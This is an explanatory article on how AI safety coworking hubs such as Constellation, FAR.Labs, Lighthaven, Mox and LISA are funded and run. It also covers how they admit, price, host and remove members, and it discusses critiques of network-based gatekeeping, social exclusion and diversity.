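# Invitation-only access and social gatekeeping at AI safety hubs

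## What AI safety hubs are and what "invitation-only" means

An AI safety hub is a shared workspace for people from several organisations who work on reducing risks from advanced AI. The main ones are Constellation, FAR.Labs and Lighthaven in Berkeley, Mox in San Francisco, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). It is partly true that these places are "invitation-only", as people often describe them, but the phrase covers several quite different arrangements.

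At its simplest, a hub is an office with a kitchen. According to FAR.AI's *Programs* page, FAR.Labs provides adjustable desks with large monitors, call booths, an event space for 50 people, and catered lunch and dinner every day. Constellation has much the same, plus a weekly seminar series with outside speakers. The people who run hubs tend to emphasize conversation more than facilities. In a 2025 call for applicants, Constellation's staff described how this is supposed to work: someone mentions a project over lunch, someone else offers an idea or some help, and the two soon start working together.

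Hubs give people different levels of access. A member is a person or organisation with continuing access to a hub. A visitor comes for a day or a few weeks, either as a member's guest or on request. A visiting fellow comes for a fixed term of months through an application round, usually with costs paid. The hubs' own labels don't always match these. For example, LISA has affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation members, and its affiliates mainly get access to talks, workshops and other events.

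### Why a small field built its own offices

AI safety has many small employers and many researchers who work alone on grants. Twenty nonprofits with four staff each can share a floor, a cook and a seminar series that none of them could sensibly arrange alone. The money for this came largely from philanthropy, much of it from donors connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. EA was also an early source of the field's funding and staff. The most important of these donors for the hubs is Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

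Geography comes into it too. Joel Becker, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, made what he called the "dumb obvious case" for a San Francisco hub in a comment on Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF*, a 2026 fundraising appeal. Good work often comes out of meeting in person, expensive cities make it hard to find somewhere to meet, and San Francisco is the centre of AI work. (Becker disclosed that he lives with two of the people behind Mox. The argument doesn't depend on that, but his enthusiasm might.)

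### The Lightcone Offices, 2021 to 2023

Lightcone Infrastructure, the group that runs the web forum LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021. It intended them for people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), effective altruists, and "rationalists" (members of the community around LessWrong, who share an interest in clear reasoning). The team got the offices running in three weeks by renting from WeWork, paying roughly one and a half times the rent they thought necessary.

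Lightcone later reported that the offices cost $70,000 a month in rent, about $35,000 a month in food and drink, and about $5,000 a month in contractors, plus roughly $75,000 a year in staff time. That comes to about $1.4 million a year. A hundred or more people had more or less permanent access, so the subsidy was up to $14,000 per person per year. The team also estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in total, including guests and people who came to parties.

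The offices closed in March 2023, mainly because Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, had lost confidence in the circles they served, rather than because of cost. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, made his earlier doubts much worse. He no longer wanted to help that community grow without being sure that its growth was good for the world. His colleague Ben Pace also had a more practical complaint, that an office commits its operator to supporting a fixed set of people for a long time. Pace would have preferred something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, with perhaps a small office attached.

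### The hubs today

That is a fair description of Lighthaven, which Lightcone opened next at the former Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles information from elsewhere, says it holds up to 600 people for a conference and up to 80 overnight. Lighthaven mostly hosts programmes and events. In comments comparing it with the old offices, Lightcone's team said it had 10 to 20 permanent residents, including themselves. They also now charge for most things, which they think has made the social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic". By the definition above, Lighthaven is a borderline case because it is a venue with a small hub inside it.

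Constellation is the hub closest to the original idea, and the largest by its own published numbers. It began as a project of Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*, the record of a $3 million grant from June 2023, describes an office used by professionals from roughly 20 organisations, including some Open Philanthropy staff. Constellation became a separate legal entity the same year. According to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a summary of its tax filings, Redwood transferred the programme and $4.3 million to the new entity, which took in just under $6 million in 2023. About $1.1 million of that was revenue from services, so users paid for part of it, and nearly all the rest was grants.

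Constellation's separation from Redwood was more legal than personal, at least at first. Nate Thomas, who co-founded Redwood and ran it for two years, became Constellation's chief executive while Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* page listed him as chair of Redwood's board. Constellation now describes itself as an independent nonprofit. Its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, previously worked at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has granted Constellation almost $23 million. After the original $3 million, the funder made one grant of $3.2 million, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support*, and two totalling $16.75 million, listed in its *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*.

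Constellation's 2025 call for visiting fellows gave a figure of over 100 people a week. Two of its 2026 job adverts, *Program Coordinator (UX)* and *Talent Mobilization Program Manager*, repeat the same sentence but change the figure to over 200, from dozens of organisations. Its recruitment page in November 2026 gave no newer count. Hundreds more researchers come each year for shorter visits. The staff has grown from 11 full-time employees in an earlier advert to 49 in the company profile beside one of the 2026 adverts. Besides running an office, Constellation operates its own fellowships, supports fellowship programmes for Anthropic and OpenAI, and helps people start new organisations.

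FAR.Labs is smaller and simpler. It is run by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that was one of three organisations with their main office at the Lightcone Offices when those closed. Longer memberships are priced to cover running costs. FAR.Labs has had philanthropic support too, through a $280,000 grant from Open Philanthropy listed in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — FAR Labs Office Space*.

Mox opened in February 2025, and its founders explicitly modelled it on Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR.Labs. A year later it had 183 active members and 15 private offices, with 50 to 80 people in the building on a typical working day. Constellation's figure is weekly, so the gap between the two is probably smaller than it looks. The building covers 40,000 square feet and has room for more than 300 desks. Mox is also the least specialised of the five hubs. It doubles as a meeting place for effective altruists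 in San Francisco, and its offices have housed an animal welfare group and a robotics startup.

Mox's finances are unusually public. In early 2026 it was earning about $100,000 a month from memberships, offices and outside fellowships and spending about $130,000, and it asked donors to cover the difference and build up a reserve. A hub that depends on fees has to let in people who can pay them. Austin Chen, who raises money for Mox and works at the funding platform Manifund, admitted in the discussion under the fundraising appeal that the team spends a lot of its time looking for ways to pay the bills, such as leasing offices to tech startups.

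LISA opened in London in September 2023 and is a registered charity. Its residents include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Several training programmes use the building, and a job advert for its chief executive also mentioned individual researchers with ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities. Open Philanthropy has again been a major funder. Its grants include £563,600 for general support and, according to Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*, a further £1,268,000 in 2025. The hubs also share people. LISA's trustees, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, include Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, and Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors.

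### Four things "invitation-only" can mean

Someone working on AI safety can come to spend time in one of these buildings in at least four ways, and only one of them is strictly "invitation-only".

One is literal invitation, where the people running the hub decide that they want someone there and ask them. Pace described the Lightcone Offices this way, writing about who "is invited to the offices", although people could also apply. Constellation's *Programs* page offers ongoing access to "established individuals and organizations in our network", which suggests that people need to be in the network first. But Constellation also considers membership applications, which the coordinator in one of the 2026 adverts would help to evaluate.

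Newcomers can also apply for a hub's approval instead of waiting for an invitation. FAR.Labs, LISA and Mox all take applications for membership. The most developed version is Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, which admits a new group each quarter for three to six months. Constellation pays for travel, housing and meals but gives no regular stipend, and fellows should normally be in the office at least three days a week. Applicants must already work full-time on AI safety or something close to it. Anyone can fill in the form, which takes 20 to 45 minutes by Constellation's estimate, but not everyone who applies is admitted. More than 100 researchers came through this route in 2024.

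Some people get in through an employer. When an organisation rents space in a hub, its staff get access too, so whoever hired them has in effect decided to admit them. Much of early Constellation, with its twenty or so organisations, worked this way. Mox has a more limited version, a guest programme that gives staff of 19 partner organisations free access twice a month; 144 people had joined by early 2026. Researchers at these organisations ask their employer, not Mox, for access, so independent researchers can't get in this way.

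People can also enter as guests. Members of the Lightcone Offices brought people in so often that the team thought the true number of people passing through was 30 to 50% higher than its keycard records showed. Resident researchers at LISA can also host visitors. A guest needs a friend or colleague with a key, but doesn't have to be known to a committee. Some hubs also take requests for short visits, a route between guest entry and an ordinary application. FAR.Labs hosts visitors free for up to four weeks, Constellation takes short-term visitors from AI safety and other industries, and Mox encourages people from out of town who work on AI safety to get in touch.

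These routes differ in who decides and in what the newcomer needs, such as a reputation, a strong application, the right job or a friend. They also give different amounts of access, from lunch and some conversations for a guest to months of conversations for a member. The same building can be open for some uses and closed for others. Mox has run an AI safety coworking day with sign-up on a public events page, but its managers want to keep choosing tenants for its private offices by fit rather than by who pays most. "Selective" describes continuing access to all five hubs more accurately than "invitation-only" does.

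Critics object that hubs admit people largely through personal networks and reputation. They also say that people inside gain an unfair advantage in getting jobs and grants because they get to know the people who hire and fund. Habryka came to worry that by founding the Lightcone Offices, he had entrenched a social hierarchy with little basis in what he valued.

Organisers answer that selection protects security and trust, so researchers can talk openly about unfinished or sensitive work. They also want to keep their limited space focused on one problem. LISA's organisers describe this as maintaining a "cohesive, research-focused, and mission-aligned identity".

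## How hubs decide whom to admit

Hubs publish their prices, lengths of stay and eligibility rules, but they say much less about how staff choose between eligible applicants. Much of the public evidence on that comes from job adverts for admissions staff, which describe what the staff are supposed to do but not how often they turn people away.

### Being noticed

Constellation's staff seek people out as well as taking applications. Its 2025 job advert, *Program Manager, Hosting*, describes a role running the programmes that bring people into the building. The manager would find "high-potential participants" through direct outreach, relationships with key organisations and community networks, and would also handle unsolicited requests and applications. An older advert, *Program Manager*, describes a job that involved managing programmes like the visiting fellowship and approaching people individually.

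This means even the fellowship, which looks like an open competition, probably has some applicants whom staff asked to apply. There's nothing improper about that, and universities and companies do it routinely. But those applicants already know they're wanted, and whoever reads their forms may already know their names.

Constellation also takes referrals for visiting fellows. Anyone can email it a candidate's name and contact details, along with a reason the candidate would be a good fit. The written rule is the same for all referrers, but an email from a well-known researcher presumably counts for more than one from a stranger. The staff decide how much more.

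Constellation also advertises to people outside its circle. It posted its 2025 call for fellows on LessWrong, and USC Viterbi's computer science department in Los Angeles ran a version in its newsletter, titled *Berkeley AI Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), under a heading addressed to PhD students. Doctoral students there could therefore learn about the fellowship without knowing anyone in Berkeley.

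The smaller hubs started with people they knew. FAR.Labs opened in March 2023 and announced its first open call for applications about six months later. By then it had roughly 30 members, mostly from four "anchor" organisations, and FAR.AI was aiming for a total of 40 to 50, so roughly 60% to 75% of the planned places were filled before the public call. LISA said in its launch announcement that it had not yet advertised beyond word of mouth. A new office has good reasons to start this way, since it needs tenants quickly and its founders know who is reliable. The drawback is that the first tenants' friends are then the most likely to hear when a desk becomes free.

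An invented example shows how much this can matter even if everybody involved is fair. Suppose a hub gives 70% of its places to its members' contacts and 30% to open applicants. Some group makes up 30% of the qualified people in the field but only 10% of the members' contacts, and nobody on either route takes any notice of who belongs to the group. Its share of the places is then

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16

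or 16%, about half of what its numbers in the field would suggest. A qualified person in the group has less than half the chance of a place that a qualified person outside it has, and no one intended to exclude them. It would also be hard to put right through the open applications alone. To bring the group up to 30% of all places, the hub would have to give it about 77% of the open ones.

Whether the gap closes over time depends on whom the new members know. If each intake replaces the one before, and the members' contacts come to resemble the members, the group's share rises from 16% to 20% to 23% and keeps rising towards 30%, because people who got in through open applications bring their own contacts. If members keep recommending the same sort of people as at the start, the share stays at 16%. With no open route, it would stay at 10%.

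None of the five hubs seems to publish how many places it fills by each route, so the 70% is a guess. It seems plausible given the early numbers from FAR.Labs, although working for an anchor tenant isn't quite the same as being a member's contact. The example also assumes that contacts and open applicants are equally good on average, which may not be true. Members who recommend only people whose work they have seen closely may be better judges than someone reading a form, and a hub that ignored their recommendations would lose that information.

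### Being judged

A coordinator role that Constellation advertised in 2026 included helping to evaluate membership applications by considering "fit and theory of change". A theory of change explains the steps by which work is supposed to lead to a desired result. For example, a researcher might test AI models for dangerous abilities so that the companies building them find out in time to add safeguards or delay the release. A reviewer might doubt any of these steps, thinking that a company would have found the problem anyway or would ignore the warning. So someone can do excellent research and still be turned down because the reviewer doesn't expect it to make a difference.

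That is reasonable for a charity with limited desks to consider, but it makes admission partly a judgement about strategy, which people in AI safety disagree about a lot. "Fit" is even vaguer. Constellation's advert doesn't define it, and it could mean anything from working on the right topics to getting on with the people there.

Constellation doesn't say in any of the adverts discussed here who makes the final decision on admission. In a second 2026 advert, for a *Program Coordinator (analysis-focused)*, the job includes working out "who to admit as members into our space", again with an analysis of the candidate's theory of change. By this time Constellation was reporting over 250 people a week. It wanted a coordinator with a degree in statistics, data science or a related subject who was motivated to learn about AI safety research, but didn't ask for experience of doing any. The hosting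 manager in the 2025 advert, by contrast, had to be able to judge a candidate's technical depth and the quality of their research. Most likely junior staff prepare the cases and someone more senior decides, but that is a guess.

The published conditions for Constellation's programmes are clearer about who each one is for. According to Constellation's *Finding, connecting, and supporting top talent in AI safety*, continuing access is for established people and organisations whose work is close to its mission and "benefits from proximity to our network". The visiting fellowship is for people who haven't spent much time in the office before, but not really for newcomers to the field. In its 2025 call, Constellation described the ideal fellow as someone who already had funding and who either had a mentor or was experienced enough to direct their own work.

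LISA gave the most detailed account of its selection process when it announced itself. It said its team would judge candidates on research competence, agreement with its mission and "cultural fit", with help from an advisory board of people from its member organisations. The team would also ask for references from PhD supervisors, employers or MATS mentors. LISA planned to admit as residents mainly people who showed humility and curiosity and had a record of good AI safety research "(or a convincing reference)".

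The words in brackets are important for newcomers. A person with no publications can get in if somebody vouches for them, which is more generous than requiring a publication record. But the recommendation has to convince LISA, so in effect it needs to be a trusted reference, meaning one from someone whose judgement the decision-maker already knows how to weigh. A former MATS scholar already has one, but an equally able engineer from a bank probably doesn't, because nobody at LISA knows what it means when the engineer's manager calls them exceptional.

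The advisory board is made up of people who run organisations in the building. They know the research well and have to share the space with whoever is admitted, but they may also compete with a new organisation for staff or grants. LISA appears to have since put admissions under its chief executive, as its advert for that job listed coordinating them among the duties.

FAR.Labs and Mox say less about merit. In its first open call, FAR.AI required members to be actively working on AI safety or related work, which included field-building, advocacy and fundraising. It preferred organisations to individuals, and hoped to add one to three organisations and "perhaps a handful" of independent members. Mox also requires an application, and says it selects people who want to do focused work and contribute to a thoughtful community. Almost anyone interested in coworking could claim to fit that description,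 so admission depends on the judgement of whoever reads the application.

### The Lightcone Offices' boundary

The frankest description of how a hub chose people is a message Ben Pace sent to members of the Lightcone Offices in January 2023, when the offices were about to close. He told them what had mostly determined who got an invitation. Lightcone published the message that March.

The team invited people whose work on reducing existential risk it respected or was excited about. It also invited people and organisations in good standing among effective altruists, and those who worked for or had ties to them. Pace's examples of good standing included widely read research and major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. The team kept out people it thought would repel many others in the space, for example because they lacked basic social skills or frightened people, and people it thought had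 broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault.

Pace wrote that good standing had "really dominated" a lot of his choices over the previous twelve months, and he was unhappy about this. As far as he could tell, more and more of the people admitted on that basis were there for reasons other than caring about ethics, and he didn't know of any great work they had done.

Pace didn't explain why standing had taken over, but it may be because standing is easier to judge. Deciding whether you respect someone's research means reading it, which takes hours and some expertise. Finding out whether a large funder supports them takes about a minute, and funding is a much easier reason to defend if somebody complains. People also gain standing as soon as a well-funded organisation hires them, regardless of the quality of their own work.

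FTX is an awkward example on the list. Its funding had counted as a sign that someone belonged, but the company had collapsed by the time Pace wrote. The researchers it had funded were no worse than before, but their standing had depended partly on FTX's opinion of them, which suddenly looked much less valuable.

The rule about whom to keep out also oddly covers both people who make others uncomfortable and people who have seriously harmed someone. The case for excluding someone who has committed sexual assault is much stronger than for excluding someone who is bad at small talk. Habryka later regretted giving in to pressure to exclude socially awkward people.

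This evidence covers a single hub and comes from a manager who had become disillusioned with it. The hubs open today may choose people differently, and none seems to have published anything as candid. Still, Constellation's preference for "established" people suggests that it also gives some weight to standing.

Pace suggested a better method for one group, the MATS scholars, who had come to the offices for two and a half months at a time. He would rather have invited them to a four-day workshop first, got to know them by thinking through problems together, and then invested in a smaller number. A hub would probably learn more about candidates from four days of working with them than from their reputations. That might be feasible for thirty candidates, but not for two thousand.

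### Acceptance rates

None of the five hubs publishes an acceptance rate for membership. Constellation took at least 100 visiting fellows in 2024, but it doesn't publish an acceptance rate for that fellowship either.

The nearest available figures are for fellowships, some of which use the hubs as their offices. For example, MATS scholars who extend their projects can work from LISA. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% excluding people who didn't finish all the stages. It also accepted all prospective mentors in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026.

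According to the selection analysis by MATS (2026), the programme also began reviewing applicants centrally for summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied. Previously, each research stream had reviewed its own applicants. Central review makes it easier to hold everyone to the same standard, though it may take less account of a mentor's sense of whom they could work with.

Many other research fellowships are even more selective, with acceptance rates below 3% according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring and training. Some receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers have very little time for each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that programmes may well be losing many of the most promising candidates for fairly random reasons. Many programmes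 also admit fewer people than they have room for, so limited space can't fully explain the low acceptance rates.

The 3% acceptance rate for fellowships can't be assumed to apply to hubs. People who ask for a desk usually already have a job or a grant, and there are far fewer of them than students who would like a fellowship.

An acceptance rate would also be less informative for a hub than for a fellowship. It leaves out everyone who never applied because they thought they needed an invitation, so a hub could accept half its applicants and still be very hard to enter. It also doesn't distinguish people whom staff urged to apply from strangers. Separate figures for people whom staff approached, people whom members referred and people who applied unprompted would be much more useful.

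### How long people stay and what they pay

Most of what happens after a hub admits someone is set out in writing. The table uses the terms that LISA, Mox and Constellation have published, and those for FAR.Labs in FAR.AI's *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI*.

| Hub | Short visits | Longer stays | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | For "select" people and teams | Ongoing access for members; three to six months for visiting fellows | Fellowship free; no membership price on its programmes page |
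| FAR.Labs | Up to four weeks | Membership, on application | Visits free; membership priced to cover running costs |
| LISA | By the day or week | By the month | Shared desk £30 a day, £120 a week or £450 a month; dedicated space £648 a month |
| Mox | On a guest pass, or through a partner organisation | Month to month, or in three-month blocks | Shared desk $450 to $595 a month; dedicated desk $850 to $995 |

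FAR.Labs offers visitors four free weeks, the most generous written terms for someone who only wants to try out a hub. That is long enough to meet most of the people in a building of its size. FAR.AI still chooses the visitors, but a visit is a small commitment, so it can take a chance on someone it doesn't know.

Constellation's fellowship is longer, but nobody can be a visiting fellow for more than six months in any two-year period. After that, a fellow has to become a member, find a job with an organisation in the building, or leave. The limit frees up places every quarter and saves staff from having to tell individual fellows that their fellowship is over.

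LISA used to list four kinds of member, but its *Membership overview* now lists two, with affiliate and resident members removed. Organisation members can reserve private offices or desks for their staff, who get the privileges of residents. Visiting members can book coworking space and join the Slack chat workspace, and this membership is partly for people who normally work elsewhere and come in occasionally. Independent researchers who want to be at LISA every day no longer have their own category, though they can presumably still rent a desk by the month.

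Pricing generally involves less discretion than other parts of admission, but LISA and Mox both use judgement in deciding who gets a discount. LISA may offer a lower rate, if it considers this appropriate, to people who otherwise couldn't afford to do leading AI safety research. Mox takes 20% off its private offices for work it considers "mission-aligned", which lowers the price of a four-person office from $5,000 to $4,000 a month and saves a small nonprofit $12,000 a year.

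### Bringing guests and getting into events

Members can let in people who haven't gone through admissions, and Mox formally gives its members weekly passes for guests of their choice. A member with a shared desk gets two passes a week, a member with a dedicated desk gets four, and each person in a private office gets six. Four people sharing an office can therefore bring in a total of 24 guests a week.

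The partners in Mox's guest programme include Redwood Research, FAR.AI and GovAI. Mox treats their staff as full members on the days they visit, so they can go to members-only events. It also promises to fast-track their applications if they want to join. Fast-tracking isn't the same as a lower standard, but by the time they apply, they have an employer that Mox has already approved and some acquaintances in the building.

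Events can work in much the same way. For *Unsupervised Learning 2.0 @ Constellation*, a day of talks in Constellation's workspace, Dunn, Berezhnoi and Sleight invited researchers from frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) and from some independent research organisations. Speakers came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, among others, and the day included plenty of time for one-to-one meetings. People without an invitation could request a place.

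The hosts welcomed people who worked on frontier AI safety, and also people at frontier companies who were only interested in it. Interest alone did not qualify people who worked elsewhere. This makes sense if the aim is to influence the companies, since persuading one engineer at OpenAI may matter more than persuading several elsewhere. The same page invited anyone who wanted to work for a day from Constellation, the field's largest hub, to tell Isaac Dunn, one of the hosts, when they would be coming. People on the guest list, at least, could therefore arrange a visit with one email.

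LISA separates events from membership more strictly. On its events calendar, it gives member status only to people who have applied for and received membership, individually or through an organisation or programme.

### Being renewed or dropped

Hubs publish least about how a stay ends. Constellation's 2025 advert lists "offboarding" among the processes that the hosting manager would help to organise. Its more recent *Expression of Interest*, a general advert for its programmes team, describes "network curation", which includes a framework for the terms on which people take part and policies for choosing participants. So Constellation either has written rules on this or is writing them. It hasn't made them public, and a member's friends outside the building can't tell whether a departure was routine.

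Under the plans LISA announced at its launch, staying there would depend on residents' results as well as their good behaviour. LISA said it would routinely evaluate residents' impact to check that it was still the best place to support their work. Researchers it funded through its own fellowships would also meet its research director every two weeks and report on their progress every three months.

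LISA's current terms are much broader. They let LISA withdraw membership "in its complete discretion" from an individual, a whole organisation, one employee of a member organisation or one participant in a programme. They don't require it to give reasons or notice, or to hear an appeal.

There are decent reasons for a clause like that. If a member reports harassment, a hub needs to be able to act before it can prove anything, and without publishing the details. Many private clubs and coworking companies keep similar powers. But most people who lose a desk at an ordinary coworking company can rent another nearby, while LISA wrote at its launch that no other office in London hosted only AI safety professionals. The clause also applies to people who got in through an employer, so LISA can take away a researcher's desk while the researcher keeps the job.

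## Who is left out, and how social judgement does it

People who could easily get to a hub every day may still be left out for different reasons. Staff may turn them down, or they may never hear that they could apply, or they may hear and decide against it. Others get in but don't feel able to say what they think, so they have a desk but take little part in the conversation. Most of the testimony about this dates from 2022 and 2023, when Redwood Research still ran Constellation and the Lightcone Offices were open or had just closed.

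### Being turned away

Oliver Habryka has given the clearest admission that a hub kept people out for social reasons. In a note he wrote in October 2022, which Lightcone published in March 2023, he said he had felt very strong pressure to exclude "interesting but socially slightly awkward people" from the Lightcone Offices. He gave in, and thought this was "probably a terrible mistake".

Habryka didn't say who put pressure on him or how many people he excluded, but it's easy to see why a manager would give in. Members who find a newcomer tiresome can complain over lunch, while the person who doesn't get in usually has nobody to complain to, and nobody finds out what they would have contributed. A manager who takes every complaint seriously will therefore tend to be too strict, even without meaning to.

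Habryka also thought that the two new Berkeley offices, together with more money and status, had made the local "inner circle dynamics" a lot worse. Although he ran one of those offices, he worried about being left out of some important inner circle himself. He warned readers to discount some of this because, he wrote, people whose surroundings become more professional often feel alienated and come up with fancy reasons why they liked things better before.

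Applicants can also lose a place because of what others say about them in private. Ben Pace, who handled applications to the Lightcone Offices, wrote in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023) that he typically read some of an applicant's public writing and contacted a couple of their references whom he trusted. He said many of these references were surprisingly honest with him.

On one occasion two people from a nonprofit called Nonlinear asked to visit. The references one of them had listed were positive or very positive, but someone else told Pace about former employees who reportedly felt taken advantage of and feared retaliation if they said so. Pace let the pair come. He thought the behaviour described would be bad enough to bar someone, but if a vague anonymous report could get a person banned, anybody could abuse the system. (He later investigated and published a long list of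 allegations, many of which Nonlinear disputed.)

This rule was fair to people with a bad rumour against them, but it was less helpful to people Pace's contacts knew nothing about.

MATS, the mentoring programme, has better data on how much being known helps an applicant. Its selection analysis found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026) reports that 23 of the applicants for summer 2026 had already been trained by Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who studies the inner workings of AI models. Fourteen of them failed the common screening stage, but eight of those fourteen still got an offer or a place on the waiting list. None of the 892 applicants who failed the same screen and had no special route past it got either.

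The eight may have got through via Nanda's own, separate selection process. He had presumably seen far more of their work than a form could show, so they may have been excellent choices. But applicants he didn't know who had the same scores did not get that second chance.

A programme can give applicants a second chance without relying on personal connections. MATS also let through 14 people who had missed the cut-off but done very well on a coding test, and five of them got an offer or a waiting-list place. None of the 14 weakest candidates who had made the cut-off in the ordinary way got either. MATS has found that the coding test doesn't predict how highly mentors rate people once they start, so this doesn't prove that the five were better researchers, but it does show that a screen can reject people whom the programme's mentors want.

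### Never hearing of an opening

In 2022 a newcomer to Berkeley might not have known where the hubs were or how to apply. That summer two local effective altruists wrote a guide for visitors, but left out the addresses of the Lightcone Offices and Constellation for privacy reasons. They also left out the link to apply, and told readers that they were unlikely to get access and might not find out why if they failed. Constellation had no application form that July.

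Access to Constellation has opened up a good deal. In late 2023 it announced open applications for two programmes, one for visiting researchers and one, the Astra Fellowship, for people newer to the field. The deadline was 17 November, and Constellation promised on its *Visiting Fellows* page to make final decisions by 1 December. People can now leave their details to hear when the next fellowship round opens, but short visits and continuing access are still only for those Constellation selects.

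But an application form doesn't help anyone hear about informal events. The best illustration comes from interviews that a visitor to Berkeley conducted in February 2023. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30, most of whom had some involvement in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The resulting 23 short stories draw on the experiences of around ten people, disguised with names mostly taken from Shakespeare. The interviewer chose some stories because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising. Each speaker agreed to publication and, some months after the interview, said whether they still endorsed their statements.

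In one story, "Valentine" runs into an established professional he knows slightly or not at all. They chat, she seems to like him, and she invites him to an after-hours office party. He hadn't known that these parties existed. Several prominent alignment researchers there give him perspectives that might help with his research. He compares the experience to a computer game in which talking to the right character unlocks a new event, and decides to talk to people like her more often. He still endorsed the story when it came out.

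Nobody had excluded Valentine, and people are entitled to hold parties without advertising them. Still, he met those researchers largely by luck. Somebody equally able who took a different route home that day would have missed them without knowing it. The story doesn't identify the office, and one party can't show how much research depends on such meetings.

### Staying away

Some people know about a hub, could probably get in, and would rather not go. They are hard to count because they do not appear in the admissions records.

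The best-known complaints of this kind are in an anonymous critique of Redwood Research from March 2023. Several people had told the critics that they felt uncomfortable using or visiting Constellation, citing an unhealthy work culture and a lack of gender and racial diversity. Between five and ten people, two or three of them members, said others saw them more as potential partners than as colleagues, both in and out of the building. The critics accepted that work and private life overlap in the Bay Area's effective altruism community and that Redwood hadn't created the shortage of women in AI safety, but they thought its culture made the problem worse. Soon after publication, they removed a complaint about flirting because the incident hadn't happened at Constellation.

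A woman whose organisation had used Constellation's offices while it was getting started gave a very different account. She felt very comfortable there, and had never felt that she needed to defer to people or that they were judging her as a potential date. She said she was socially very close to Redwood. She also said her experience might not be strong evidence about other people's, because she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes oblivious to things that bother others. She was also wary of pressure to balance the numbers of men and women, because at other places that had done this by hiring women for non-technical jobs, people assumed that the women they met weren't technical.

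The two accounts can both be true, because an office can suit some women and put others off. Those who dislike it are more likely to leave or never join, so asking only the people still there would make almost any office look more welcoming than it is.

Discomfort extended beyond women and minorities. In his 2022 note, published by Lightcone, Habryka wrote that many people in alignment found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that many people he had considered promising a few years earlier now actively wanted to avoid it. Many said they thought better away from it, although he didn't know whether their work showed it. One AI safety researcher who did a PhD in Berkeley complained in an online discussion about the local community's sameness and deference, but conceded that for a long time it was the only place to go for people who worried about AI risk. Anyone who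 stayed away therefore had few other colleagues.

None of the five hubs seems to publish figures on its members' gender or ethnicity. The closest recent data are again from MATS, whose *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) gives the numbers of applicants and successful candidates by gender for four successive cohorts. The percentages below are calculated from those numbers. Successful candidates are those who received an offer or a waiting-list place, and MATS had to estimate their numbers for the two earlier cohorts.

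| MATS cohort | Women's share of applicants | Women who succeeded | Men who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Most of the gender imbalance at MATS was already present among applicants, before MATS read any applications. Over four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men succeeded, with women doing better than men in two cohorts and worse in the other two. In summer 2026, 918 men and 430 women applied. If the women had succeeded at the same rate as the men, about six more of them would have got through, and women's share of successful candidates would have risen from 28% to 32%.

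Similar success rates for men and women don't prove that the selection is fair, because women should succeed more often if those who apply are stronger on average. MATS also partly hid applicants' identities from reviewers in 2026, which a hub manager can't do when asking around about a candidate. The similar rates still suggest that a hub worried about its gender balance should look at who applies as well as whom it rejects. The figures for race are too small and incomplete to conclude much from.

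On its fellowship page, Constellation now especially encourages women and underrepresented minorities to apply, and tells people who are unsure about their fit to apply anyway. It may also arrange a paid residency, or help find funding, for someone who couldn't otherwise afford to come. The money is probably more useful than the encouragement, which is unlikely to change the mind of somebody whose friends disliked working there.

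### Working on the wrong subject

People may also stay away because the hubs don't count their work as AI safety. Critics outside the effective altruism network have focused on this in the last year or so.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and a colleague at the Data & Society Research Institute, argues that the field defines safety in a way that leaves out racism. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, eight mentioned race and none made it a central concern.

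Some of that gap comes from the method. Each paper could have only one main category, and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally be classified as ethics. But Silva also found that only three of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in the language of safety. The separation therefore seems real, and researchers on race apparently keep to it too.

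Paper counts don't show who gets a desk, but they are relevant to hubs because staff ask whether a candidate's work fits the mission. Somebody who studies how a hiring algorithm treats Black applicants can guess that the answer is probably no and not apply. An organiser could reply that a hub for preventing catastrophes from advanced AI isn't obliged to cover every harm from AI, any more than a cancer institute has to study heart disease. That's reasonable as long as the hub is open about its scope, but less convincing if the people inside then speak for AI safety as a whole.

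AI safety and AI ethics researchers both collaborate mostly within their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an analysis of co-authorship, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics specialists. Shared offices in Berkeley are unlikely to be the main cause, because the pattern is nearly as strong among ethics researchers, who mostly don't work in them.

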